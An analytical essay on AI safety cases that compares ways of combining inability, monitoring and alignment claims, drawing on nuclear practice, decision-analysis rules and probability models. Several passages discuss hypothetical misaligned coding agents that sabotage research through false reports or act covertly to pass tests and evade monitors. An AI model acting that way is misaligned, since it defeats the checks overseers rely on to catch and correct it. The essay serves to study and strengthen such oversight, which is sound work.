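# When strength in one AI safety argument may offset weakness in another

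## What a safety case is and how its claims can be joined

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and in the past few years researchers and companies have begun to draft them for AI systems. A safety case for an AI system usually rests on several claims: that the model has no goals that would lead it to cause serious harm, that it lacks the abilities it would need to do so, and that the people and programs monitoring it would catch misbehaviour in time. These claims are never equally well supported. Whether a well-supported claim can offset the weakness of a badly supported one depends a good deal on what the claims are about and how the author of the case has joined them.

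The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) directs British nuclear inspectors to look for a clear trail in a safety case from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand". Evidence is a record of what people measured or observed, such as test results, a mathematical proof or an inspection report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree with one claim at the top. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, and that a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The top claim in its illustrative AI case is that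 the yearly probability of an event killing a thousand people or more stays below one in ten million.

The method began in the British nuclear industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. That year, the UK's *Nuclear Installations Act* restricted reactors to licensed sites, except for those of the state's own atomic energy authority. Operators licensed under the Act must now produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Other industries adopted the method after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics doubted that following fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about their own hazards.

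A safety case can also be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all fourteen people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case from 2004–05. That safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel was close to heat. The protection against leaks was weak, and there was no fire suppression to back it up. Haddon-Cave also cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic" safety case, whose author admits that some part does not quite work as intended but says this is acceptable because of something else. Every offset has this form,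 and the reason given may be sound engineering or an excuse.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. Aerospace engineers argue from decisions made throughout design and development, whereas the AI literature mostly argues from tests on a finished model. A developer who starts with a finished model can no longer design out a weakness and has to look for something to offset it.

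### Four families of argument

Most later work on AI safety cases uses the four types of argument in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control) or is firmly law-abiding (trustworthiness), or because the head of a reliable security firm vouches for its safety (deference). A developer making an inability argument claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer relies on restrictions such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that it would not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the word of other AI systems whose judgement has proved credible.

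An inability claim is that a model could not cause the harm even if it tried. A monitoring claim, the most common kind of control claim, is that people or programs would notice harmful actions and stop them in time, whatever the model's goals. An alignment claim, a kind of trustworthiness claim, is that the model has no goals or tendencies that would lead it to cause serious harm.

Clymer and colleagues rate each argument by the greatest strength it could reach. A "weak" argument can only supplement others. A "moderate" one can bring the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level when combined with others of similar strength. A "strong" one could do so by itself. They also rate each argument's scalability, meaning how capable a system can become before the argument stops working.

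| Family | Greatest strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|
| Inability, shown by tests for dangerous abilities | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Trustworthiness, by ruling out a model that only pretends to be safe | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trustworthiness, by reading a model's beliefs from its internals | Varies | Strong |
| Deference to truthful AI advisers | Varies | Strong |

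The inability argument is rated "strong" because a developer can show a wide margin between what a model can do and what a catastrophe would require. It is also the first argument to fail as models become more capable, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as supporting and copying itself on the internet.

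When Clymer presented the work online, one reader objected that almost no argument on the list is strong in the defined sense, even for someone willing to accept a 2% chance of catastrophe, and that the acceptable level should be at most 1% and preferably 0.1%. Clymer replied that the labels mark an upper limit on an argument's strength, and that the inability argument is clearly sufficient for GPT-2, an early and weak language model. The reply is fair, but an argument that might one day be strong may still be only moderate when a company has to decide whether to deploy. A moderate argument needs support from others, which is why people are interested in combining them.

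### Two senses of offset

A company that doubts its model's alignment can add a safeguard or gather more evidence about the model. A safeguard could be a second program that checks the model's actions and blocks suspicious ones. It lowers the chance of harm by stopping some of the model's harmful actions from taking effect, but it doesn't improve the model itself. To gather evidence, the company could search the model's internal workings for signs of deceptive reasoning. If it finds none, people have more reason to believe the model is aligned, but the model is as dangerous or harmless as it was before.

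In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) make the same distinction between uncertainty in the world and confidence in a claim about the world. If a reactor's protection software handles 4,603 realistic and independent test demands without a failure, its engineers can say with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. One in a thousand is a bound on the software's failure rate, and 99% is the engineers' justified confidence in that bound. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call these internal and external probability, respectively.

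Nuclear engineering has examples of both kinds of offset. The first is between safeguards: a protection system can have two channels, one measuring temperature and the other pressure, so that either can act if the other fails. The second is between arguments. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs, which are separate lines of argument for the same claim, each with its own evidence and assumptions. One leg drew on the quality of the development process and the other on direct analysis and testing of the finished software. The testing leg made the claim of safety easier to believe, but it made the reactor safer only in so far as it found faults that someone could repair.

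The two kinds of offset differ when a claim turns out to be false. If a model is misaligned after all, all the evidence that it was aligned was misleading, and more of the same would not have helped. A working monitor would still provide protection. But the monitoring claim needs evidence too, so the two kinds of offset are seldom completely separate in practice.

### Three ways of joining claims

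In the strictest arrangement, every claim must hold, so strong evidence for some claims cannot make up for weak evidence for another. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent by debate: two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the systems according to that judgement. The safety case requires four claims: training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play; a system that plays this way makes mistakes in only a small share of cases; that share does not grow much during deployment; and the setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

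The probability rule has the same consequence. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. The result can never exceed the probability of the weaker claim. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer is 90% sure of each of four claims. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails, confidence in all four together is 0.9 multiplied by itself four times, about 66%. A developer who cannot assume independence may add up the doubts instead, four times 10%, and conclude that confidence is at least 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations and have stopped doing so for general use, since the figure sinks at every level of the tree almost regardless of how good the argument is. They point out that subclaims sometimes address different circumstances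 and sometimes address the same circumstance in diverse ways, and in the latter case confidence should be able to rise.

That is the situation where each leg would suffice alone. The rule becomes

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)].

Two independent legs that each give 90% confidence give 99% together, because the claim lacks support only if both legs fail. Bloomfield and Littlewood use these figures to define independent arguments, and think that real arguments will seldom meet the definition. For example, one leg might be a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification, and the other a long run of tests. The proof assumes that the specification is correct, and the tests can reveal a mistake in it, so they cover a weakness of the proof. But a single test failure would also be a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, for the proof's conclusion that the program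 has no faults.

A single case can mix the two arrangements. As Clymer and colleagues roughly restate a safety rule of the AI company Anthropic, a system is probably safe if either it cannot replicate by itself, or the company has secured its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and monitors its actions well. A solid claim that the system cannot replicate by itself therefore makes up entirely for poor security, but superb security does not make up for poor monitoring, because the second option requires both.

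Philosophers of argument draw a related distinction between linked and convergent support. In *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, Hitchcock (2014) explains that premises give linked support when they work together, and convergent support when each counts separately towards the conclusion. His linked example is that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, which it would not be if there were life. Neither premise proves the point without the other. His convergent example is a list of objections to the death penalty, including that it is irreversible and that it deters no better than long imprisonment. Claims that must all hold are linked. Legs that would each suffice look convergent, but Hitchcock would object to the label because convergent reasons belong to one argument and need one overall judgement, whereas legs are several arguments, and a reader should assess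 each as if the others did not exist.

Theorists still disagree about how to combine those separate assessments. According to Hitchcock, the philosopher John Pollock held that the strongest argument alone sets the degree of justification, so two arguments of strength 90% still give 90%. Another theorist, Selinger, lets independent arguments accumulate by the formula 2x + 2y − 2xy − 1, on a scale where one half means neither acceptable nor unacceptable. This gives 98% for the same pair. Selinger's degrees are not probabilities, so they are only roughly comparable with the 99% above, but Pollock's approach does conflict with the other two. Hitchcock sees the disagreement as a clash of intuitions that no known argument settles.

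The remaining arrangement concerns events. Harm occurs only if several things fail in a row, so the probabilities of the failures multiply. Clymer and colleagues divide the risk from an AI system acting on its own into the probability that it makes at least one competent attempt at catastrophe and the probability that, if it does, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The arithmetic is the same as for two sufficient legs, but neither claim has to be true outright. For example, a monitor that catches only half of all harmful acts could not support a safety case by itself, but it still halves the risk.

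Suppose a company has an internal coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on the company's own machines. For illustration, assume a 10% chance that the agent is seriously misaligned and would attempt something harmful, and a 10% chance that the company's monitor would not catch a harmful act until too late. If the two are independent, the chance of unnoticed harm is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If new evidence doubled the chance of misalignment to 20%, the company could offset this by halving the monitor's miss rate to 5%, which would bring the chance of unnoticed harm back to 1%. The calculation depends on independence, because if misalignment also helps the agent evade the monitor, the chance of unnoticed harm could be as high as 10% even with the original numbers.

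The two 10% figures also measure different things. The chance of misalignment reflects uncertainty about one model, which either is or isn't misaligned, while the miss rate is the share of many attempts that go uncaught. The 1% risk therefore applies to a single attempt, or to a company that withdraws the agent the first time it catches one. If the company only blocks the attempts it catches, and a misaligned agent tries ten times, the chance that at least one attempt goes uncaught is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, and the overall risk is about 6.5%.

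Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument from their debate sketch, whose four claims must all hold. They suggest using it alongside other types of argument, such as those based on tests that give a model staged opportunities to misbehave, experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made faulty, and studies of a model's internals. The debate argument as a whole would then be one of several independent arguments, and they hope that these, though each is flawed, may together make a decent safety case.

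## Decision analysis on when a high score may outweigh a low one

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the study of choices that serve several aims, such as where to build a factory when the cheapest site is also the most polluting. An analyst scores each option on each criterion and applies a rule that turns the scores into a verdict. A rule is compensatory if a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Analysts have argued for more than half a century about when to use such rules, and part of that argument applies to a safety case whose claims have uneven support.

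Suppose a developer scores two AI systems from 0 to 1 on how well the evidence supports each of three claims. All the numbers are invented. System A has an excellent monitor but little evidence of alignment. It scores 0.95 for monitoring, 0.20 for alignment and 0.60 for inability. System B is middling on all three, with 0.60 for monitoring, 0.60 for alignment and 0.55 for inability.

### Sums and rates of exchange

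The most familiar rule is the weighted sum,

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.583.

In a weighted sum, a weight works as a rate of exchange between criteria rather than a measure of importance. Roy and Bouyssou, in *Decision-aid*, an introduction to the field, define this "substitution rate" as the gain on one criterion that exactly makes up for the loss of a point on another. If monitoring has twice the weight of alignment, a gain of 0.2 on alignment offsets a loss of 0.1 on monitoring, whatever the starting scores. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off in much the same way and lists twelve common mistakes in setting one.

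Weighting two scores equally still sets a rate of exchange between them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a gain of 0.05 on a legal test is not necessarily the same amount of improvement as a gain of 0.05 on a quantitative test, even if both are scored from 0 to 1. The paper separates this from the question of whether a gain on one test may offset a failure on the other. A developer who averages monitoring and alignment scores has taken a position on both questions, perhaps without noticing.

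A sum also assumes that preferences are independent. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *A general model of preference aggregation* that if two options differ on only one attribute, the preference between them must not depend on the attributes they share. Someone who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish breaks this condition. The condition concerns what people want, not whether two safeguards fail independently. A weighted sum makes the stronger assumption that a point on one criterion always adds the same amount to the total. This describes monitoring poorly, because improving a monitor from 0.60 to 0.95 matters a great deal if the model is probably misaligned and hardly at all if it is almost certainly aligned.

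Weighted sums can also favour lopsided options. Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007) give an example in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, which they credit to Pekka Korhonen. One product scores 10 for quality and 0 for cheapness, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4.5 on both. No choice of weights puts the third product first, because the better of the two extremes always gets at least 5. If it scored 5.5 on both, it would win with equal weights. They also report that a Polish law once required public bodies to publish the criteria and weights for each tender in advance. Buyers found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some then added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which made the tenders less transparent than before.

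### Rules that limit compensation

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. It lets scores offset each other in proportion, so doubling one cancels out halving another, but a single zero makes the result zero. System A now gets 0.485 and system B gets 0.583.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, fits several rules into one formula, the generalised mean:

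M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The power mean is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. The lower p is, the less a high score offsets a low one. System A's overall score falls from 0.583 with the ordinary average to 0.485 with the geometric mean, 0.389 with the harmonic mean and 0.20 with the minimum, while system B's never falls below 0.55.

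Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on ten mental abilities. The average was 58%, but the geometric mean was only 16%, largely because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories. A true zero would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati by convention replaced it with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would have doubled the result.

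An analyst can also set a pass mark on every criterion and accept only the options that reach all of them. A veto threshold is a pass mark on one criterion, and the analyst rejects any option below it whatever its other scores. A veto threshold of 0.30 on alignment rules out system A. Pass marks do not rank the options that remain.

In a lexicographic order, the analyst ranks the criteria and compares options on the first, using the next only to break a tie. Even the smallest lead on the first criterion decides the result, so higher scores on later criteria can't offset it. B wins if alignment is ranked first, and A wins if monitoring is. Wierzbicki and colleagues recommend a variant for some problems that compares the options' lowest scores, regardless of criterion, then their second-lowest if those tie, and so on.

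ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French analyst Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, compares options in pairs. In the simplest version, option a outranks option b if two conditions hold:

- the criteria on which a is at least as good as b carry a large enough share of the total weight, at least one half
- b does not lead by too much on any other criterion.

The weights here are like votes, and Roy and Bouyssou warn against reading them as rates of exchange. The second condition, ELECTRE's veto, applies to the gap between two options, whereas an ordinary veto threshold is a fixed level that an option meets or misses by itself.

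With equal weights and a required share of 60%, system A outranks system B because it leads on monitoring and inability, which carry two thirds of the weight. If a lead of 0.40 on any criterion counts as a veto, B's lead on alignment prevents A from outranking it. B does not outrank A either, because alignment carries only a third of the weight, so the two systems are incomparable. Later versions of ELECTRE ignore differences too small to matter. If A's lead of 0.05 on inability counts as a tie, that criterion supports both systems. B's share then rises to two thirds, and B outranks A.

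| Rule | System A | System B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.583 | 0.583 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 0.485 | 0.583 | B |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.55 | B |
| Veto threshold of 0.30 on each claim | Fails on alignment | Passes | B |
| Lexicographic, alignment first | 0.20 | 0.60 | B |
| Lexicographic, monitoring first | 0.95 | 0.60 | A |
| ELECTRE without a veto | Two thirds of the weight | One third | A |
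| ELECTRE with a veto on leads of 0.40 | Blocked | One third | Neither |

### Nine sites for a nuclear plant

In the 1970s, the consultants Keeney and Nair advised the Washington Public Power Supply System, an electricity supplier in the north-western United States, on nine possible sites for a nuclear plant. They used six criteria: public health and safety, loss of salmon, other biological effects, social and economic effects, the look of the power lines, and cost. Roy and Bouyssou (1986), in *Comparison of two decision-aid models*, later worked out what the advice would have been under the ELECTRE method.

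Keeney and Nair converted each site's performance on each criterion into an expected utility, a score that takes both uncertainty and attitudes to risk into account. To do so they asked people to choose between imaginary lotteries. They then combined the six utilities with the formula

g = (1/k) × [(1 + k·k₁g₁)(1 + k·k₂g₂) … (1 + k·k₆g₆) − 1],

where g₁ to g₆ are the utilities, k₁ to k₆ are their weights, and the weights fix the constant k. Cost had the largest weight (0.400), followed by health (0.358) and salmon (0.218). Since the six weights added up to more than 1, k was negative, about −0.33, so that a high score on one criterion slightly reduced the value of a high score on another. The formula is valid only if preferences are independent in the required ways. According to Roy and Bouyssou, tests for this exist but are so hard to carry out that their results are unconvincing. They also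 note that the study team itself had answered many of the questions meant for the electricity supplier.

For their own model, Roy and Bouyssou used the same data but ignored small differences, such as a mile of power line, and added vetoes for large gaps on the main criteria. They had no access to the supplier either, so the vetoes reflected their own view of the problem. They ran the model with more than 100 sets of parameters to find out how much this mattered.

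Both models put site S3 first, and both put S5 and S6 near the bottom. They differed on S1, which was the worst site for health and salmon but very good on most other criteria. The utility model ranked it third of nine. The ELECTRE model put it among the bottom three, and Roy and Bouyssou would have dropped it from further study. S8, a site with no great strengths or weaknesses, ranked fifth in the utility model and just behind S3 in the ELECTRE model.

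This is good evidence that the choice of rule can determine how a lopsided option ranks. We can learn little about the rules from the agreement on S3, as the two analysts admit, because S3 was good on almost everything. The study also doesn't show which model was right about S1. Roy had invented one of the methods, nobody could check either ranking against an outcome, and the two analysts concluded that one problem may have several valid answers.

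S1's weakness was also relative to the other sites. The worst population index among the nine sites was 0.057, which Keeney and Nair's scale converts to a health utility of about 0.72, compared with about 0.95 for the best site. Every site would have passed a minimum utility of 0.5. ELECTRE penalized S1 for scoring much worse than other sites, which is a sensible reason to prefer another site but not a reason to call S1 unsafe. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system at all needs an absolute standard, so a fixed threshold is more useful to it than ELECTRE's veto, which depends on gaps between options.

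### Preferences and probabilities

People's values determine how many salmon are worth a million dollars a year. Monitoring, alignment and inability differ from salmon and money because people care about all three for the same reason, which is that each affects the probability of serious harm.

Wierzbicki and colleagues call two criteria compensatory if there is a reason, other than personal preference, to trade one for the other at a particular rate. Building costs and running costs are compensatory because the interest rate on a loan converts one into the other, but money and human lives are not. By this standard, safety claims are compensatory provided that someone can explain how the harm would occur.

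Suppose the scores of systems A and B are the probabilities that each claim is true, and that the claims are independent. If harm requires all three claims to be false, the risk is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 1.6%, for A and 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 7.2%, for B. A's risk is less than a quarter of B's, although the geometric mean, the minimum and the veto all ranked B higher. If safety instead requires all three claims to be true, the probability of safety is 11.4% for A and 19.8% for B, so those rules ranked the systems correctly.

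How harm arises also determines how much one score must rise to offset a drop in another. If harm requires all three claims to fail, a drop in A's monitoring score from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the risk, and A's alignment score would have to rise from 0.20 to 0.60 to return the risk to its original level. Under the equal-weight sum, a rise of only 0.05 would be enough. Keeney and Nair's formula can express the correct rule. With k = −1 and every weight equal to 1, it gives one minus the product of the three probabilities of failure. But a developer would have to choose those values based on how the safeguards work, and interviews about preferences would not reveal them.

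System A's advantage depends heavily on its monitor's miss rate. If the monitor would miss 22.5% of a misaligned model's harmful actions instead of 5%, and B's score is accurate, the two systems are equally risky. If it would miss more than 22.5%, B is safer. A monitor might well do this much worse against a model that is trying to evade it than it did in tests. The chance that the high score is wrong is therefore a reason to distrust lopsided systems, even when harm requires every safeguard to fail.

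Combining safety and capability scores with an arbitrary weight can rank a riskier model above a safer one. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for collecting evidence under the EU's AI rules. Its dashboard combines a model's safety score s with a general capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is a dashboard setting. Low capability can therefore offset a poor safety score, as in the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. With w at one half, a model that scores 10 for safety and 10 for capability gets 30, while a model that scores 50 for both gets 50 and ranks higher. Yet if harm requires both a harmful tendency and the ability to act on it, and the scores are read as percentages, the risk is 90% × 10% = 9% for the first model and 50% × 50% = 25% for the second. General capability is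 also only a rough guide to the ability to cause a particular harm.

Using the lowest score as the overall score suits a different situation, where an adversary can choose which weakness to attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one successful attack, such as taking control of the auditor or altering the records, so strength elsewhere does not help.

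*AI Sandboxes* (2026), on test environments for AI, restricts the minimum in a similar way. It caps a claim about deployment at the weakest dimension, but counts only dimensions whose failure alone would invalidate the argument, so a backup safeguard would not normally count. The paper adds that the cap is not a probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension do not prove that the dimensions are sufficient together. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluation scores, goes further and recommends the minimum as the default for all safety-critical evaluation, while asking evaluators to state and calibrate whatever rule they use. That default is cautious when every condition must hold, but it can favor the more dangerous system when one working safeguard is enough, as it did with B.

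### Objections to vetoes

With a fixed threshold, a tiny difference can decide whether an option passes or fails. Expert Choice's *Screening* (2019), a help page for decision software, gives the example of a buyer who sets a limit of $100 and so never considers a far better product at $101. In the AI example, an alignment score of 0.31 passes and a score of 0.29 fails, though no existing test of alignment could distinguish between them.

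Vetoes and minima also discard information. Fourati observes that with a minimum, only improving the weakest score raises the result. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model, three example audits get the same overall grade of 0, yet the average probability that the audit catches and reports a fault is zero for one, 3% for another and 29% for the third. The minimum can also identify the wrong weakness. In another of their examples, the lowest grade is for control of the auditor, where the model assumes a 60% chance that the auditor reports a fault. The grade for shared components is higher, but the corresponding chance of catching the fault is only 51%. Splitting one grade into two on a single scale could also change the overall grade without any change to the audit.

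The choice of threshold also matters. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of AI agents from their software repositories and caps the rating of any agent that fails a safety gate. Its gates, which the authors set by judgement, matter more than its scores. The safety gate alone limits the ratings of 20 repositories, and relaxing it by one point changes 13 final ratings. Some gated abilities had no rating because the relevant file was missing from the evidence. Averaging would have limited the effect of one missing file.

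Supporters of vetoes can answer much of this. Instead of rejecting a result near the threshold outright, the analyst can send it for review or ask for more evidence. The lost information matters less if the veto only decides which options are acceptable and a finer score then ranks them. Weights are also as arbitrary as thresholds, though less visibly. The remedy in both cases is to vary them and see whether the verdict changes. Roy and Bouyssou found that they could vary their vetoes over a fairly wide range with little effect on the ranking of sites, while in *AgentStripes* a single point made a large difference.

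A developer can also derive a minimum alignment score from the risk it will accept. Suppose a company will accept a 2% chance of harm, that harm requires all three claims to fail, and that the inability claim has a probability of 0.60. Suppose too that no result from the company's tests could justify assuming that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of harmful actions. Then the probability of misalignment must be no more than 0.02 ÷ (0.10 × 0.40), or 50%, so the company would reject any system with an alignment score below 0.50. It would reject system A for this reason. System B meets the minimum, but the company would still reject it because its total risk is 7.2%. The minimum depends on how far the company can trust the monitor, and better evidence about the monitor would lower it. That seems a better basis for a veto than a feeling that alignment is too important to trade away, although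 the numbers may be hard to defend.

### Gates for AI systems

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 adopt non-compensatory gates for AI, which are conditions a system must meet whatever its other scores. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI that supports family caregivers, gives zero to any model that ignores an explicit sign of crisis, such as a user saying they want to die, or that offers a medical diagnosis. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes excluding uses of AI that violate minimum rights, then comparing the rest on several criteria. Compensatory scoring, in which a high score can offset a low one, also remains in use. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, adds up scores for avoiding harm, noticing the threat and completing the user's task, with the largest weight on avoiding harm.

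The arguments for gates are mostly logical. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on a critical dimension. For example, with three equal weights, a system scoring 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67 and beats one scoring 0.5 on all three. The paper concludes that a score may rank acceptable systems but should not decide which are acceptable. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives a similar proof and an invented case in which a platform's AI is about to suspend a user's account because of a high total score, although nobody has checked the context. These proofs are correct about what a sum permits, but they assume that the critical condition is necessary, which is what is in dispute when a developer wants a monitor to offset doubts about alignment.

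Neither Lavi nor Ahn tests the rule, and Ahn says the proposal comes with no implementation or data. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, comes closest, with a study of an AI coding agent that may change a file only if every check, or gate, passes. Zabolotnii built 174 cases, half with a planted fault, and compared the gates with a weighted sum of the same warning signals. With weights and a threshold taken from a software vendor's example, the sum let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, while the gates let through none. But once Zabolotnii tuned the weights and threshold in hindsight, the sum made the same decision as the gates in every case.

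Zabolotnii also proves why the two rules agree. For yes-or-no warning signals, they agree whenever the threshold for refusal is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to stop the action, and the tuned sum works as a set of gates. The comparison cannot show that gates are the right rule, since the test was designed so that the correct answer in each faulty case was to refuse or to ask a human. It also does not measure the practical downsides of refusals, and Zabolotnii acknowledges that a strict gate can do harm, for instance by delaying medical care.

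A further trial used 124 new cases, which an AI model from another company wrote without seeing the gates. This time the gates and the tuned sum let through the same 35 of 79 planted faults. Some of these were harmless by design, such as dummy passwords that the scanner deliberately ignores, but at least 16 exposed real gaps in what the checks could detect.

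## Probability models of two arguments for the same claim

A company might claim that its coding agent will not do serious harm unnoticed. It could support the claim with one argument that the agent is aligned and another that a monitor would catch a harmful act. Either argument would be enough if it were sound, so the claim is in danger only if both are wrong. The probability of that is

P(misaligned and missed) = P(misaligned) × P(missed | misaligned),

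where "missed" means that the monitor would miss a harmful act if the agent attempted one.

The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not the two failures are independent. But the second number must be the miss rate for misaligned models. A company may have measured only something else, such as the miss rate on harmful acts that testers wrote or told an ordinary model to carry out. Anyone who uses that figure in the equation assumes that a misaligned model would be no harder to catch.

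### A common cause

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of misalignment and a 10% miss rate. If the two are independent, the risk of unnoticed harm is 1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent can act covertly, hiding what it does from tests and monitors.

| | Agent can act covertly (10% chance) | Agent cannot (90% chance) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
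| Misaligned | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Monitor would miss a harmful act | 91% | 1% | 10% |
| Both | 50.05% | 0.05% | 5.05% |

The overall probabilities of misalignment and monitor failure are still 10% each, but the risk is about 5% instead of 1%. The monitor would miss 50.5% of harmful acts by misaligned agents, and 10% × 50.5% is 5.05%. The two failures are independent within each column and are linked only because the company doesn't know which column its agent belongs in.

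The ability to act covertly can be correlated with misalignment without causing it. The company relies partly on tests to rule out misalignment, and a misaligned agent that can act covertly could pass them. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of alignment when an agent can act covertly, and the company should remain more suspicious of such an agent.

The example also shows which improvements are worth making. If engineers made the monitor perfect against agents that cannot act covertly, the risk would fall only from 5.05% to 5.01%. If they instead found evidence that lowered the chance of covert ability from 10% to 1%, and the other figures in the two columns stayed the same, the risk would fall to about 0.55%. This is a good reason to assess covert ability separately, as at least one published risk report does.

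Without any information about how two failures are linked, probability theory gives only a range for the probability that both occur. If the failures have probabilities a and b, that range runs from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b), which here is 0 to 10%. The risk is zero if the monitor would catch every misaligned agent, and 10% if it would miss exactly the misaligned ones.

The risk is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, so a strong claim can offset a weak one even if the two are not independent. If the chance of misalignment really is 1%, the risk cannot exceed 1%, however poor the monitor. Independence matters when a company wants to combine two middling claims into a strong one.

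### A channel that may be perfect

Engineers of reactor protection systems face the same difficulty with pairs of safety channels. In Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the explanation starts from the fact that some situations are harder to handle than others. If one program fails, the situation was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail too, even if a separate team wrote it. For channels A and B, with failure rates p_A and p_B,

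P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B measure how difficult each situation is for each channel, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two difficulties rise and fall together. The coding agent's risk has the same form: 1% from the product and 4.05% from the covariance. Engineers seldom know the covariance, although experiments have repeatedly found that diverse programs do not fail independently.

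Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem for one kind of system. The primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that its design has no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails, however long it operates. Assessors can't be certain that a channel is perfect, but they can give a probability that it is not.

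Let p_A now be the primary channel's failure rate and p_B the probability that the secondary channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the primary channel fails and the secondary one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect secondary channel, namely that it fails whenever the primary one does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B imperfect).

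They then argue that the imperfection of B "tells us nothing" about whether A will fail on this particular demand, once A's failure rate is known. The first factor is therefore p_A, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The covariance disappears because perfection, unlike failure, does not vary from one demand to another. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it does not make B more likely to have been badly designed.

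In practice, assessors do not know either number exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both, which gives C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no common cause. With values Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible for a well-designed system (C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻²), the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from the common cause. For the coding agent, treating covert ability as a common cause that always defeats both safeguards gives a risk of about 10%, a conservative estimate that is twice the correct figure.

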